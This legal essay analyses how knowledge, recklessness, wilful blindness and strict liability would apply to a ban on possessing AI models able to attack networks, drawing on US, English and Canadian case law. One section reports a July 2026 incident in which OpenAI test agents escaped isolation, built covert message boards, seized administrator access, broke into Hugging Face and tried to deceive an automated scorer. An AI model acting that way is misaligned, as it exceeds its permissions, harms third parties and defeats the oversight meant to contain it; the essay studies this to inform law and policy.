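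For a possession offence, the relevant risk is that the model has the prohibited ability. How much risk is justifiable depends on the harm a model with that ability could cause, the benefits of keeping the model, and the effort and expense of checking. A 15% chance that a parcel contains a bomb is more serious than a 15% chance that it contains fireworks.

As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model with the ability would cause an average of $100 million of damage. If a developer thinks there is a 15% chance that its model has the ability, the expected damage is 0.15 × $100 million, or $15 million. An expert test that catches 90% of the remaining capable models could prevent up to $13.5 million of this. If the test costs $500,000, skipping it is very hard to justify.

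At 2%, the careful developer has an expected loss of $2 million. Another round of tests that caught half the remaining cases would save at most $1 million, and might cost more than that because the testers would have to invent new methods. But if the possible damage were $10 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million, and further tests or precautions would be worth their cost. A small chance of enormous harm can therefore be a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Jurors would not have to do this calculation, and skipping tests that were worth their cost is not always a gross deviation.

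Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, a case that shows the difference between a high probability and a serious risk. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs, which killed a neighbour after repeated warnings and about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. The trial judge thought that murder required her to have known that someone's death was highly probable, but the California Supreme Court required only that she was aware of endangering another person's life. The ruling concerned murder, not the Code's definition of recklessness, but repeated warnings would matter in the same way in a prosecution of the warned developer.

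Prosecutors have had less success against manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew about the design flaw and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company or its engineers. Both cases involved deaths, whereas a possession offence can be complete before anyone is hurt. Jurors might be even more reluctant to convict a developer whose model had done no damage.

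Michael Lefevour (1995), in *26 U.S.C. Sec. 5861 (d) Requires Mens Rea*, argued that the Supreme Court should have decided *Staples* on recklessness. He thought the gun statute required a separate mental state for each of its three objective elements, and that knowledge was too high a requirement for the gun's physical characteristics. He agreed with the Court about what should alert an owner to strict regulation, but not about how this applied to Staples. He concluded that Staples was reckless, and therefore guilty, because the rifle had been visibly altered and Americans have no tradition of lawfully owning such weapons.

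Separating the elements is a sensible way to read a possession offence, and the Hawaii court that required only recklessness about a gun's illegal qualities did much the same. The conclusion about Staples himself is less secure. A visible alteration is good evidence that an owner noticed a risk, but the jurors never decided whether Staples had noticed the alteration or understood what it meant. Ordering a new trial would have been better than upholding his conviction.

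Specialised training is the closest thing AI models have to a visible alteration. A developer that trained its model on thousands of hacking exercises would have trouble denying that it had noticed the risk, while someone who downloaded a general-purpose model could more easily deny it.

In the running case, a developer should count as reckless about the ban only if it considered that its own model might be able to attack networks. Prosecutors might argue that every developer has noticed this risk, because everyone in the field knows that models can have unexpected abilities. That argument is too broad, as was the similar argument about convertible rifles in *Staples*.

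### Whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Browning's moral argument depends on the equal culpability thesis, the claim that wilfully ignorant offenders are as blameworthy as those who know. Sarch tests this claim by comparing two people who differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. Sarch's test would compare the warned developer with a company that ran the specialist's tests, watched the model break into a network, and kept and published the model anyway.

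One reason to blame the warned developer less is that it might have acted differently if it had known. It may have cancelled the tests because it would have felt obliged to delete the model after a bad result, whereas its counterpart saw the result and carried on. But the warned developer kept everyone else from learning about the danger, and it could not design safeguards for an ability it had refused to examine. If it would have published the model whatever the tests showed, there is little moral difference between the two developers.

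Sarch thinks some wilfully ignorant people, but not all, are as culpable as knowing offenders. In his view, people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for others' legally protected interests. A court should treat ignorance as knowledge only if the defendant's culpability matches the type and degree the legislature was targeting. By this standard, a developer that cancelled tests to protect its launch would be a better candidate for conviction than one that cancelled them because an earlier test had broken into a real company's systems.

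Some of the critics Kennedy cited in *Global-Tech* also think the reason for staying ignorant matters. Kennedy gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying, and doubted that this lawyer is obviously as culpable as one who knowingly helps the client to lie. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, whom Sarch discusses, regard the typical wilfully ignorant person as simply reckless. Sarch agrees that wilfully ignorant people are always at least reckless, but thinks that refusing to investigate can make some of them worse than reckless.

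Husak and Callender object for a different reason. They argue that a court should not convict someone under a statute whose terms that person did not meet, even if the person is as culpable as someone who did. They imagine Smith and Jones, who each have a gem and the same evidence that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to check. Jones could check by scratching a ruby with it, but chooses not to. If Smith's evidence is too weak to count as knowledge, so is Jones's, because refusing to test the gem adds no evidence. Husak and Callender conclude that courts sometimes convict wilfully ignorant people who lack the knowledge the statute requires.

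A legislature can answer this objection by writing wilful blindness or recklessness into the offence, but practical concerns would remain. The law professor Kenneth Simons (2022) accepts the wilful blindness doctrine in principle but thinks courts should narrow it or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly. AI cases would make the doctrine harder to apply that way, since jurors would have to judge both what a developer believed and how much it could have learned from a cancelled test.

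### A duty to find out

Neither *Jewell* nor *Global-Tech* required the defendant to have a separate legal duty to investigate. If a person believes a fact is highly probable, deliberately avoiding confirmation is enough to satisfy the knowledge requirement. A duty matters more when a developer has done nothing, because criminal law usually punishes a failure to act only when the person had a duty to act.

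The Supreme Court considered such a duty in *Spurr v. United States* (1899), about a bank officer who certified a cheque for more than the account held. It said jurors could presume a wrongful purpose if he deliberately kept himself ignorant of the balance or was "grossly indifferent to his duty" to check it. The majority in *Global-Tech* treated this as an early form of wilful blindness. Kennedy replied that *Spurr* was about inferring a wrongful purpose and had not made ignorance a substitute for knowledge. The bank officer's job required him to check the balance, whereas Staples had no comparable duty to take his rifle to a gunsmith.

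A developer might have a duty to test under a statute, a licence or a contract. It is less clear whether a published safety policy creates such a duty, since it may be only a voluntary promise. Still, a developer that broke its own promise to test would find it harder to argue that testing was unusual or impractical. Without a duty to test, a prosecutor would have to rely on the developer's suspicion.

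The doctrine of wilful blindness can create a duty to investigate in practice, even where the statute does not mention one. Under US money-laundering law, businesses investigate their clients partly because they fear prosecution if they ignore warning signs. An AI possession offence could similarly push developers to follow up on alarming results. It would do little to make them look for abilities they had never suspected, so a legislature that wants routine testing should require it directly.

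### Verdicts under both standards

The table covers the eight months before the outsiders' discovery. The middle column applies *Global-Tech* to an offence that requires knowledge, and the last column applies the Code's definition of recklessness.

| Developer | Wilful blindness counts as knowledge | Recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Guilty through actual knowledge, so the doctrine is unnecessary | Guilty |
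| Warned | Probably guilty if it believed the specialist | Very probably guilty |
| Cursory | Not guilty, unless it thought the ability highly probable and chose a weak test to avoid confirming it | Guilty if it realised that its test left a serious risk |
| Careful | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Unaware | Not guilty | Not guilty |

If the warned developer thought the specialist was exaggerating and put the chance at 20%, it would not be wilfully blind but could still be reckless.

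If the developer ran only a cursory test, the prosecution would want to know who chose it and what alternatives they had considered. An email rejecting a better test as "too likely to find something" would be strong evidence under both standards.

Sarch would extend the law to some people in the unaware developer's position. He argues that courts should treat certain negligent people as reckless if a motive kept them from becoming fully aware of a risk. A company that never thought about hacking because everyone there wanted an early launch might count as reckless, but one that had never come across the issue would not. His proposal would be difficult to apply because jurors would have to decide why a thought had never occurred to someone.

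The careful developer's position can change while it still has the weights. Suppose five months after the developer's tests, another team publishes a technique that reveals hacking ability in several similar models. If the developer reads about this and decides not to test again, its earlier results no longer justify the risk. It may be reckless from then on, and wilfully blind if it now thinks the ability highly probable.

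## Whose knowledge counts inside a company

Each of the five developers is a company, and a company has no awareness of its own. If the knowing developer "saw" its model break into a network, someone on its staff saw it, and a court must decide whether that person's knowledge counts as the company's.

A possession offence for dangerous models would apply mainly to companies. People who download published weights can possess them too, and perhaps so can an engineer who runs the servers, but few individuals could afford to train a leading model. The company also decides where the weights are and who can use them. For example, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another firm's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped all work with the model mainly responsible and moved its weights to restricted storage.

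### Employees and senior managers

US federal law holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. Courts attribute both the employee's act and the employee's guilty state of mind to the company. The rule is called *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) traces its use in criminal law to a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railway company.

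English law is narrower. It requires a senior manager to have acted within the scope of their authority, though this test is still wider than the one it recently replaced, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026).

Suppose only a junior tester at the knowing developer watched the break-in, and nobody more senior read the tester's report. An American prosecutor could argue that the company knew at once, because watching tests was the tester's job. In England, the company would have a good defence until the report reached a senior manager. The warned developer would probably be no better off in England, since cancelling an expert test is the kind of decision senior managers make.

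The English rule favours companies in which bad news reaches managers slowly. Under the American rule, a court can convict a company because of something that one junior employee saw and its managers never heard about.

Possession adds a difficulty for American prosecutors because the offence requires both control and knowledge, which different employees may hold. The tester knows what the model can do but may be unable to delete it, while the engineers who control the weights may know nothing about the test. To convict the company, a court would then have to combine one employee's control with another's knowledge.

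### Adding up what employees know

The best-known authority for combining employees' knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with a single sum of more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The jury convicted it of 31 wilful failures to report, although McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted.

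The appeals court upheld the bank's convictions. According to LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, the court held that a company can wilfully break this law through its employees' collective knowledge or through flagrant indifference to its obligations. The court reasoned that a company should not escape liability just because each employee held only part of the information and none saw what it meant as a whole.

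Later courts have resisted this idea. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of claiming payment while knowingly breaking conflict-of-interest rules. The trial judge had told jurors that they could combine employees' knowledge, and they returned a $6.49 million verdict, according to Gibson Dunn (2011). The appeals court ordered a new trial. It objected to proving a company's state of mind by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", in words that Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes. Another appeals court had criticised collective knowledge in 2003, according to Midpage's *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*

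Both of the later cases were civil claims under the False Claims Act, so neither overturned *Bank of New England*. But the 2010 decision is a strong argument against combining knowledge in a criminal case. The False Claims Act covers reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge, and the court still would not let jurors find either one by combining what several innocent people knew. *Bank of New England* is easier to defend where the law already requires a company to gather information, as it required banks to report large cash withdrawals. A ban on possessing a model does not, by itself, require a company to gather information.

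### Two teams that never compare notes

Suppose a developer's evaluation team sees a new model get halfway through a simulated attack on a well-defended network before failing. A product team at the same company has built a scaffold that helped earlier models complete long tasks they used to leave unfinished. The new model could finish the attack with this scaffold, but neither team reads the other's reports.

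Even under *Bank of New England*, it is doubtful that this developer knows about the ability. One bank employee might know that a customer had withdrawn $15,000 in cash, and another that the bank had to report withdrawals over $10,000. Together, these facts prove that the bank had to report this withdrawal. The two teams' facts do not prove that the model can break into the network, because a scaffold that helped earlier models may not help this one much. An employee who had read both reports would have strongly suspected the ability and had good reason to test for it. Combining employees' knowledge should not give a company more knowledge than one person with all the same facts would have had.

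That combined suspicion could be enough to convict under a rule modelled on section 28 of Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act. Recklessness is harder to prove because nobody here had noticed the risk.

The prosecution would have a better case if the two facts together amounted to the forbidden ability. The evaluation team might know that the model took over "test network 7" unaided, while the infrastructure team knew that network 7 was an exact copy of a well-defended bank's network. A court that followed *Bank of New England* could find that the company knew of the ability, while one persuaded by the 2010 decision would still want a single employee who understood both facts. If managers had kept the teams apart to stop anyone connecting the facts, the prosecution could rely on wilful blindness instead.

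### Measuring what a company could find out

In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) proposes measuring a company's knowledge by how efficiently and reliably its systems could establish a fact. The proposal builds on a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include outside objects, such as a notebook they rely on. Some legal scholars have applied this theory to companies' databases and software.

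Perrier calls each way of establishing a fact a pipeline. One pipeline might search the company's files, have a language model summarise the results, and then check the summary. Its score is

score = (1 − e) / (1 + T/T₀),

where T is the pipeline's expected time or other cost, T₀ is a reference time that depends on the context, and e is its total error rate. If errors in retrieval (r), generation (g) and verification (v) are independent, then

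e = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v).

A company's score for a fact is the highest score of any pipeline available to it. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which should depend on the stakes and the legal standard.

Perrier tested the formula on two imaginary companies searching the same 62 documents, with a threshold of 0.7 for knowledge. In one task, LegacyCorp's keyword search found the right documents in 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, while ModernCorp's AI search took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. Neither made an error, but LegacyCorp fell below the threshold because its search took about four seconds longer. Perrier describes the simulation as a toy, but a slow search that succeeds should still give a company knowledge.

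The formula can also count a company as knowing something that nobody there has found out. Suppose an expert hacking test takes ten days and has a 10% error rate. Whether the company passes the 0.7 threshold would then depend on the reference time chosen. A reference time of ten days gives a score of 0.9/2, or 0.45. A reference time of 90 days gives about 0.81, so the company would count as knowing without running the test.

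Perrier avoids this result when applying the formula to legal standards, where a company has actual knowledge only if it has run the procedure. If it could have run the procedure but didn't, it has at most constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known. A court applying *Staples* would require actual knowledge. Constructive knowledge is closer to negligence, and treating it as actual knowledge would mean convicting the cursory and unaware developers of an offence whose required mental state they lacked.

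Even with that distinction, the formula does not account for test results. A developer whose excellent test did not find the ability gets the same score as one whose equally good test did. The score therefore measures how well a company could learn whether something is true, not whether the company knows it is true.

To identify wilful blindness, Perrier looks for a check that the company deliberately avoided even though it required very little effort or was very reliable. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A query would find any such transactions in a few seconds, but a manager tells staff not to run it. Disabling a search index that contains incriminating documents would also count.

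A high score is useful evidence of avoidance, but it does not show that anyone believed the fact was highly probable, which *Global-Tech* also requires. A large company could run thousands of quick searches on any day, and skipping most of them is not suspicious. The metric is most useful for judging whether a company took reasonable care to find information it already had.

### The July 2026 incident

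In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to isolate each agent. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's research network.

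METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the right-hand column of the table relies on OpenAI's own account in its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for each other in Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | Around May 26, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
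| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test and found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control; their leaders were unaware of the message board; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody detected the break-in |
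| July 16–17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on July 19 led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. That might support an accusation of negligence, but for an offence that requires knowledge, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew a particular fact.

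No possession offence applied to OpenAI, but the incident shows how the attribution rules would work. Under the American rule, the company knew about the message board by late May if watching the agents was part of that team's job. Under the English rule, it would matter whether anyone on the team was a senior manager. OpenAI would not count as knowing about the Hugging Face break-in before July 20 under either rule, because no employee knew that the company's agents were responsible.

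The relevant fact under the running case's ban is that the model could break into well-defended networks unaided. By July 5, different employees had seen forbidden internet access, a message board and the takeover of Artifactory. Together, these observations gave OpenAI strong reason to suspect serious hacking ability, but taking over an internal package store does not prove the ability the ban covers. The attack on Hugging Face was much better evidence, but hundreds of agents had pooled their work and used leaked passwords, so a court might still doubt that the model had acted "unaided".

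### Unread logs and a model's own account

From July 11, OpenAI's systems contained detailed records of the attack on Hugging Face. Three investigators working with METR spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They used about $400,000 of computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

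Unread records like these should not count as a company's knowledge. In *Bank of New England*, the bank's knowledge was the combined knowledge of its employees, and here no employee knew about the break-in. Perrier's approach comes closer to counting the records, since OpenAI says the monitoring system it later deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI was not running that system on these tests in July, so it is debatable whether the system counts as available. One of Perrier's examples suggests that it might, because it treats a bank as having constructive knowledge of money laundering when the bank had the data and staff to build a better detector but didn't. That is a reasonable argument for negligence, but it does not show that the bank knew about the laundering.

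A fairer rule would treat a logged result as the company's knowledge once an alert about it reaches an employee whose job is to respond. A company that switched off its alerts to avoid learning what its model had done could still be wilfully blind. If a legislature wants companies to read their logs, it can require them to review test results within a fixed number of days.

One agent also wrote that it had run commands on a Hugging Face server, and another reasoned that the attack was arguably unauthorised. If employees had written these notes while doing their jobs, an American court could have attributed their knowledge to the company. But Slabe points out that an AI system is not an employee and has no guilty mind to attribute. Mukherjee and Chang add that an artificial agent's knowledge is difficult to attribute to the company using it when the agent goes beyond its instructions, as these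 agents did.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe writes that courts would infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct, but doubts that such patterns would be easy to prove. There may be no pattern at all for a latent capability, because the model has not yet used it.

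A model's account of itself can also be wrong. METR found that the agents believed an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks and went to great lengths to deceive it, but OpenAI's scorer made no such check. A model's statement that it can break into networks is still a reason to test whether it can, and an employee who reads the statement may form a suspicion that counts as the company's.

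A model that has never tried to break into a network may have written nothing about whether it could, which would leave the weights as the only trace of the ability. If a court treated everything in the weights as the company's knowledge, every developer would be deemed to know about every latent capability as soon as training ended. The prosecution would not have to prove anything more about the company's state of mind, even if the developer had been careful.

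## Liability without knowledge

A legislature can state openly that ignorance is no defence, so that developers can be convicted regardless of what they knew. Courts in the United States and Britain have accepted such laws for more than a century, mostly for businesses whose products can injure the public. American lawyers call these crimes public welfare offences.

### Drugs, food and acid

Federal prosecutors charged a group of sellers with supplying derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form that the Narcotic Act of 1914 required. The trial court dismissed the indictment because it did not allege that the sellers knew what the drugs were. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Balint* (1922). Chief Justice Taft concluded that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and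 had chosen to protect the buyers. He thought Congress had probably also considered that sellers have a chance to find out what they are selling and that prosecutors have trouble proving what a seller knew.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to company officers in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs but could not agree on whether the company was guilty. The Court upheld his conviction, and Justice Frankfurter wrote that such laws put the risk on a person who is otherwise innocent but stands "in responsible relation to a public danger". Justice Murphy dissented because there was no evidence of personal guilt, and he thought Congress had to speak clearly before a court imposed the stigma of a conviction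 on someone like Dotterweich.

The food and drug statute made one exception for sellers, who were immune if their supplier had signed a guarantee that the goods complied with the law. An AI statute could similarly protect a company that adapts someone else's model and holds a signed statement of the original developer's test results. That would leave the risk with the business best placed to test the model, though an honest developer could guarantee only what its tests had shown.

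John Park's case tested how much a corporate officer has to do. He was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors found similar conditions in a Baltimore warehouse the next year. When they returned in March 1972, conditions there had improved, but there were still rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but the jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

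*United States v. Park* (1975) is less strict than its reputation suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions, and Chief Justice Burger wrote that managers with enough authority must prevent violations as well as correct them. But the statute did not require anything "objectively impossible". If an officer presented evidence of being powerless to prevent the violation, the prosecution had to prove otherwise. Justice Stewart dissented over the jury instructions but agreed with the standard, which he called "the language of negligence".

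Under an AI law modelled on *Park*, prosecutors could charge both the company and the chief executive who had authority over testing. The careful developer's chief executive would claim to have been powerless, since nobody could have found the ability with the methods then available. A prosecutor would answer that the executive could have decided not to train the model, or not to keep it. The Court did not have to consider that argument, because Park could have kept rodents out of 16 warehouses without closing the business. If a company can be sure of complying only by leaving the industry, the law is much harsher than the one Park broke.

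Prosecutors might also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), but it gives them only limited support. The company had shipped sulfuric and hydrofluosilicic acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the shipping regulations, and the company argued that this required knowledge of the regulations. Justice Douglas disagreed, writing that dangerous materials are so likely to be regulated that anyone who knows they have them must be presumed to know about the rules. He contrasted acid with pencils, dental floss and paper clips, which a person would not expect the law to regulate so closely.

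Douglas also said that the Court was not imposing strict liability. A person who shipped acid honestly thinking it was distilled water would not be guilty. A developer whose model has a latent capability is much closer to that person than to International Minerals, which did not claim to have mistaken its acid for something else. The decision leads to the same result as *Freed* for a developer that knew what its model could do but had never read the ban.

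### How well the reasons fit

A model that can break into well-defended networks is at least as dangerous as mislabelled medicine, and the people at risk are just as unable to protect themselves. Notice is also easier to establish for leading developers than for a student who has downloaded a free model.

Knowledge is hard to prove because a company controls its own records and its engineers understand them better than any prosecutor does. That is a reason to make the company explain itself, but the careful developer has no hidden knowledge to reveal. A rule that relieves prosecutors of proving knowledge makes sense when many defendants are lying about what they knew, and it only harms a defendant who is telling the truth.

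The analogy to AI developers is weakest on the defendant's opportunity to find out, which both Taft and Frankfurter relied on. A drug seller can send a sample to a chemist and get a dependable answer. *Park* quotes an earlier case, *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which says that the accused can usually prevent the violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. That holds for a developer who tested only cursorily, but not for one who tested carefully and still missed the capability.

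Courts have usually accepted public welfare offences more readily when the penalties were light and a conviction did little damage to a person's reputation. Dotterweich's crime was a misdemeanour, and Park's fines came to $250. A possible ten-year sentence was one reason the Court in *Staples* required knowledge. This limit isn't firm, since Frankfurter noted that the crime in *Balint* carried up to five years. Even so, a ban on AI models that can attack networks would fit poorly within it if the ban didn't require knowledge. Even with a small fine, a conviction for possessing a prohibited cyberweapon would make a company look like an arms trafficker, which is far more damaging than a grocer's conviction over mouse droppings.

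### The torch and the antique revolver

English courts have gone much further with guns. Prosecutors charged Danny Deyemi and Annie Edwards with possessing an electric stun gun, which the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits. The defendants said they had thought it was a torch. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence, so they pleaded guilty and appealed. According to LCCSA's *R v (1) Danny Deyemi (2) Annie Edwards* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only that they possessed the object and that it was a prohibited weapon, not that they knew, or even could have known, what it was. The case summary *Deyemi and Another, Regina v* says the court explained that Parliament had intended a "draconian prohibition" to control dangerous weapons.

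The rule had already applied for 30 years to people who knew they had a gun. Antique guns kept as curiosities needed no certificate, and Howells believed the revolver he had bought dated from 1860 or 1870, but it was a fake. The court upheld his conviction because his honest belief was irrelevant, according to *R v Howells*, a summary for law students. The catchwords in ICLR's *R v Howells*, the entry for the official law report, describe the belief as held on reasonable grounds. Owners of old guns also had to interpret a vague exemption, because statute did not define an antique firearm until March 2021, according to the CPS's *Firearms*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales.

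Howells knew that he had a revolver, which should alert anyone that regulations might apply. His closest counterpart in AI is a developer that knows it has a powerful model but wrongly believes that an exemption covers it. Deyemi and Edwards said they thought they had a torch, which the law doesn't regulate, so if they were telling the truth, they had no such warning.

*Deyemi* is therefore the closest decided parallel to an unrecognised capability under a law that accepts no excuse. The defendants knew they had the object, but they thought it was ordinary and useful and did not recognise the dangerous function it had all along. Four of the five developers could say the same about the weights, the exception being the one who knew, but under the rule in *Deyemi* none of the five would have a defence.

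The stun gun case differs from the careful developer's in two important ways. First, anyone who suspected the torch could have examined it or asked a shopkeeper, and an expert could have quickly identified it as a stun gun. The court therefore did not need to say that it made no difference whether the defendants could have known what it was. That statement would decide the case of the careful developer, who could not have known. Second, the manufacturer designed the stun gun to give shocks, and the section covers weapons "designed or adapted" for that purpose. Nobody designed the model to break into networks, so an AI ban in the same words might not cover it until the outsiders adapted it.

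The defendants in *Deyemi* had not made the stun gun, whereas a developer chose to create its model and profits from it, so it is somewhat fairer to hold the developer responsible for what the model turns out to be. This argument does not apply to someone who only downloads the weights.

Defendants charged with a strict liability offence can dispute little except control. In *Jenkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2020), a High Court case, a passenger produced a stun gun in Stuart Jenkins's car. He told her to get it away from him, and she put it in the glove compartment. He drove on for about ten minutes before police stopped them. The court upheld his conviction because he knew the stun gun was there and could have insisted that she leave with it. A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers has far more control over them than Jenkins had over the glove compartment.

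### A gun that its examiner did not suspect

Another English case is closer to a latent capability than *Deyemi* in one respect, because the object became dangerous only after someone worked on it. Orette Williams owned a Turkish-made gun called the Blow Crazy, which fired only blanks and had a metal plug in its barrel. The prosecution's forensic scientist took it apart with an Allen key and a pin punch, removed two plugs from an inner gun with a screwdriver, and got it to fire specially made live ammunition. He testified that he had not suspected this was possible until he dismantled the gun. He then searched the internet for three to four hours and found instructions for taking it apart, but nothing to suggest it could be converted.

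The Firearms Act 1982 treats an imitation gun as a real one if a person can convert it without special skill, using common household tools. A legislature would need a similar test for AI, based on how hard a latent capability is to elicit. But the Act gives a defence to an accused who can "show" that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the gun was convertible.

Williams argued that he only had to raise this defence, after which the prosecution should have to disprove it, as in the drugs case *Lambert*. In *Williams v R* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that he had to prove it on the balance of probabilities. The judges reasoned that an owner knows where and how he got a gun, while prosecutors might find it very hard to prove that he had reason to be suspicious. They also thought having a convertible gun was unusual enough to call for an explanation. Williams had bought several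 deactivated weapons and had not answered police questions. The jury had convicted him, and he had received five years in prison.

According to *Bradish*, a 1990 decision the judges quoted, Parliament had allowed no such defence for ordinary prohibited weapons because an accused could too easily lie convincingly about not recognising an object as a weapon, even if he had the burden of proof. The same worry applies to some extent to AI companies. A developer could claim not to have known about almost any ability of its model, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

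Still, Parliament was less strict about objects with hidden potential to become weapons than about finished weapons. It accepted that an owner might reasonably not realise that an object could be converted with a few tools. A legislator using gun law as a model for an AI offence should therefore give more weight to the 1982 Act than to *Deyemi*. A careful developer could use its test records to prove the defence. Williams had no comparable records, and his defence failed despite the examiner's surprise.

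Even the strict firearms offences allow a few excuses. Thomas Gregory said he had found a sawn-off shotgun in a wood, at first meant to keep it, and then set off to hand it to the police. The trial judge called the offence "absolute". In the Court of Appeal's *R. v Gregory* (2011), Lord Judge upheld the conviction but corrected that label to strict liability. The difference matters because someone who grabs a gun from an attacker in a classroom might have a defence of duress or necessity, and Lord Judge doubted that it would be fair to rely only on prosecutors' good sense to spare them. The outside researchers in the running case might hope for similar treatment, but their case would be weak because they spent weeks looking for the ability and no emergency forced them to take possession of it.

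### Courts that resisted

The best-known English authority against strict liability is *Sweet v Parsley*, which the House of Lords decided in 1969. Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented a farmhouse near Oxford, let the rooms to tenants and visited only occasionally. After police found cannabis there, magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking it. The Lords quashed the conviction because she had not known about the smoking. Lord Reid said that when a statute does not mention a mental state, courts should presume that Parliament did not mean to make criminals of people who were in no way blameworthy. He considered this presumption weaker for minor regulatory breaches than for serious crimes, which carry real disgrace.

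The court in *Bradish* considered *Sweet* and still held that the offence of possessing a prohibited weapon requires no guilty mind, because of the danger such weapons pose and the purpose of the legislation. A court facing an AI ban that named no mental state would have to choose between these two lines of authority. Stephanie Sweet's position is closest to that of a developer whose users do something illegal with its model without its knowledge. Deyemi and Edwards, like the developer in the running case, faced liability for what they themselves possessed.

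American courts can strike down a strict possession offence as unconstitutional. In *State v. Blake* (2021), police in Washington State found a small bag of methamphetamine in the coin pocket of Shannon Blake's jeans. She said a friend had bought the jeans second-hand and given them to her two days earlier. State law made possession a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and the prosecution did not have to prove that she knew about the drug. Earlier decisions had allowed a defence of "unwitting possession", but the accused had to prove it, and the trial judge found that Blake had not. The Washington Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional because it punished innocent and passive behaviour. The legislature has since made knowledge part of the offence.

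Florida's highest court reached the opposite result in *State v. Adkins* (2012). It upheld a law that no longer required prosecutors to prove that the accused knew a substance was illegal, but let the accused raise ignorance of that fact as a defence. Florida prosecutors still had to prove that the accused knew the substance was there, which Washington had not required.

The Florida law is closer to the running case. A developer knows that it has the weights but does not know their character. Unlike Blake, who was passive, it spent months and a great deal of money creating the model. *Blake* would be more useful to a person who bought a second-hand computer and never noticed a set of weights on its drive. A developer that cites *Blake* will have to persuade a court to extend it from people who did nothing to people who acted but could not foresee the result.

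### Reasonable care as a defence

In *R v Sault Ste-Marie* (1978), Canada's Supreme Court recognised a category of offence between those that require a guilty mind and those that allow no excuse based on care. The city of Sault Ste. Marie had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company's site polluted a nearby creek and river. Prosecutors charged the city under an Ontario water-protection law that mentioned no mental state. Justice Dickson thought that requiring proof of knowledge would make such laws too hard to enforce, but that convicting someone who had taken every reasonable care would be unjust. He therefore held that the accused could escape conviction for an offence in the middle category by proving due diligence. He placed public welfare offences in this category unless the legislature clearly provided otherwise.

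The accused can prove the defence by showing either that they reasonably believed facts that, if true, would have made the conduct innocent, or that they took all reasonable care to avoid the violation. For a company, Dickson looked at whether it had set up a proper system to prevent the offence and had taken reasonable steps to make the system work. In 1985 the same court held that the Canadian constitution forbids imprisonment for an offence that allows no excuse.

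Canadian lawyers call the middle class of offences "strict liability" and those without a defence of care "absolute liability", which can confuse readers of English and American cases. The burden of proof can also decide the verdict. Suppose jurors think there is a 40% chance that a developer took reasonable care. They would have to acquit if the prosecution had to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, but must convict if the developer has to prove care on the balance of probabilities.

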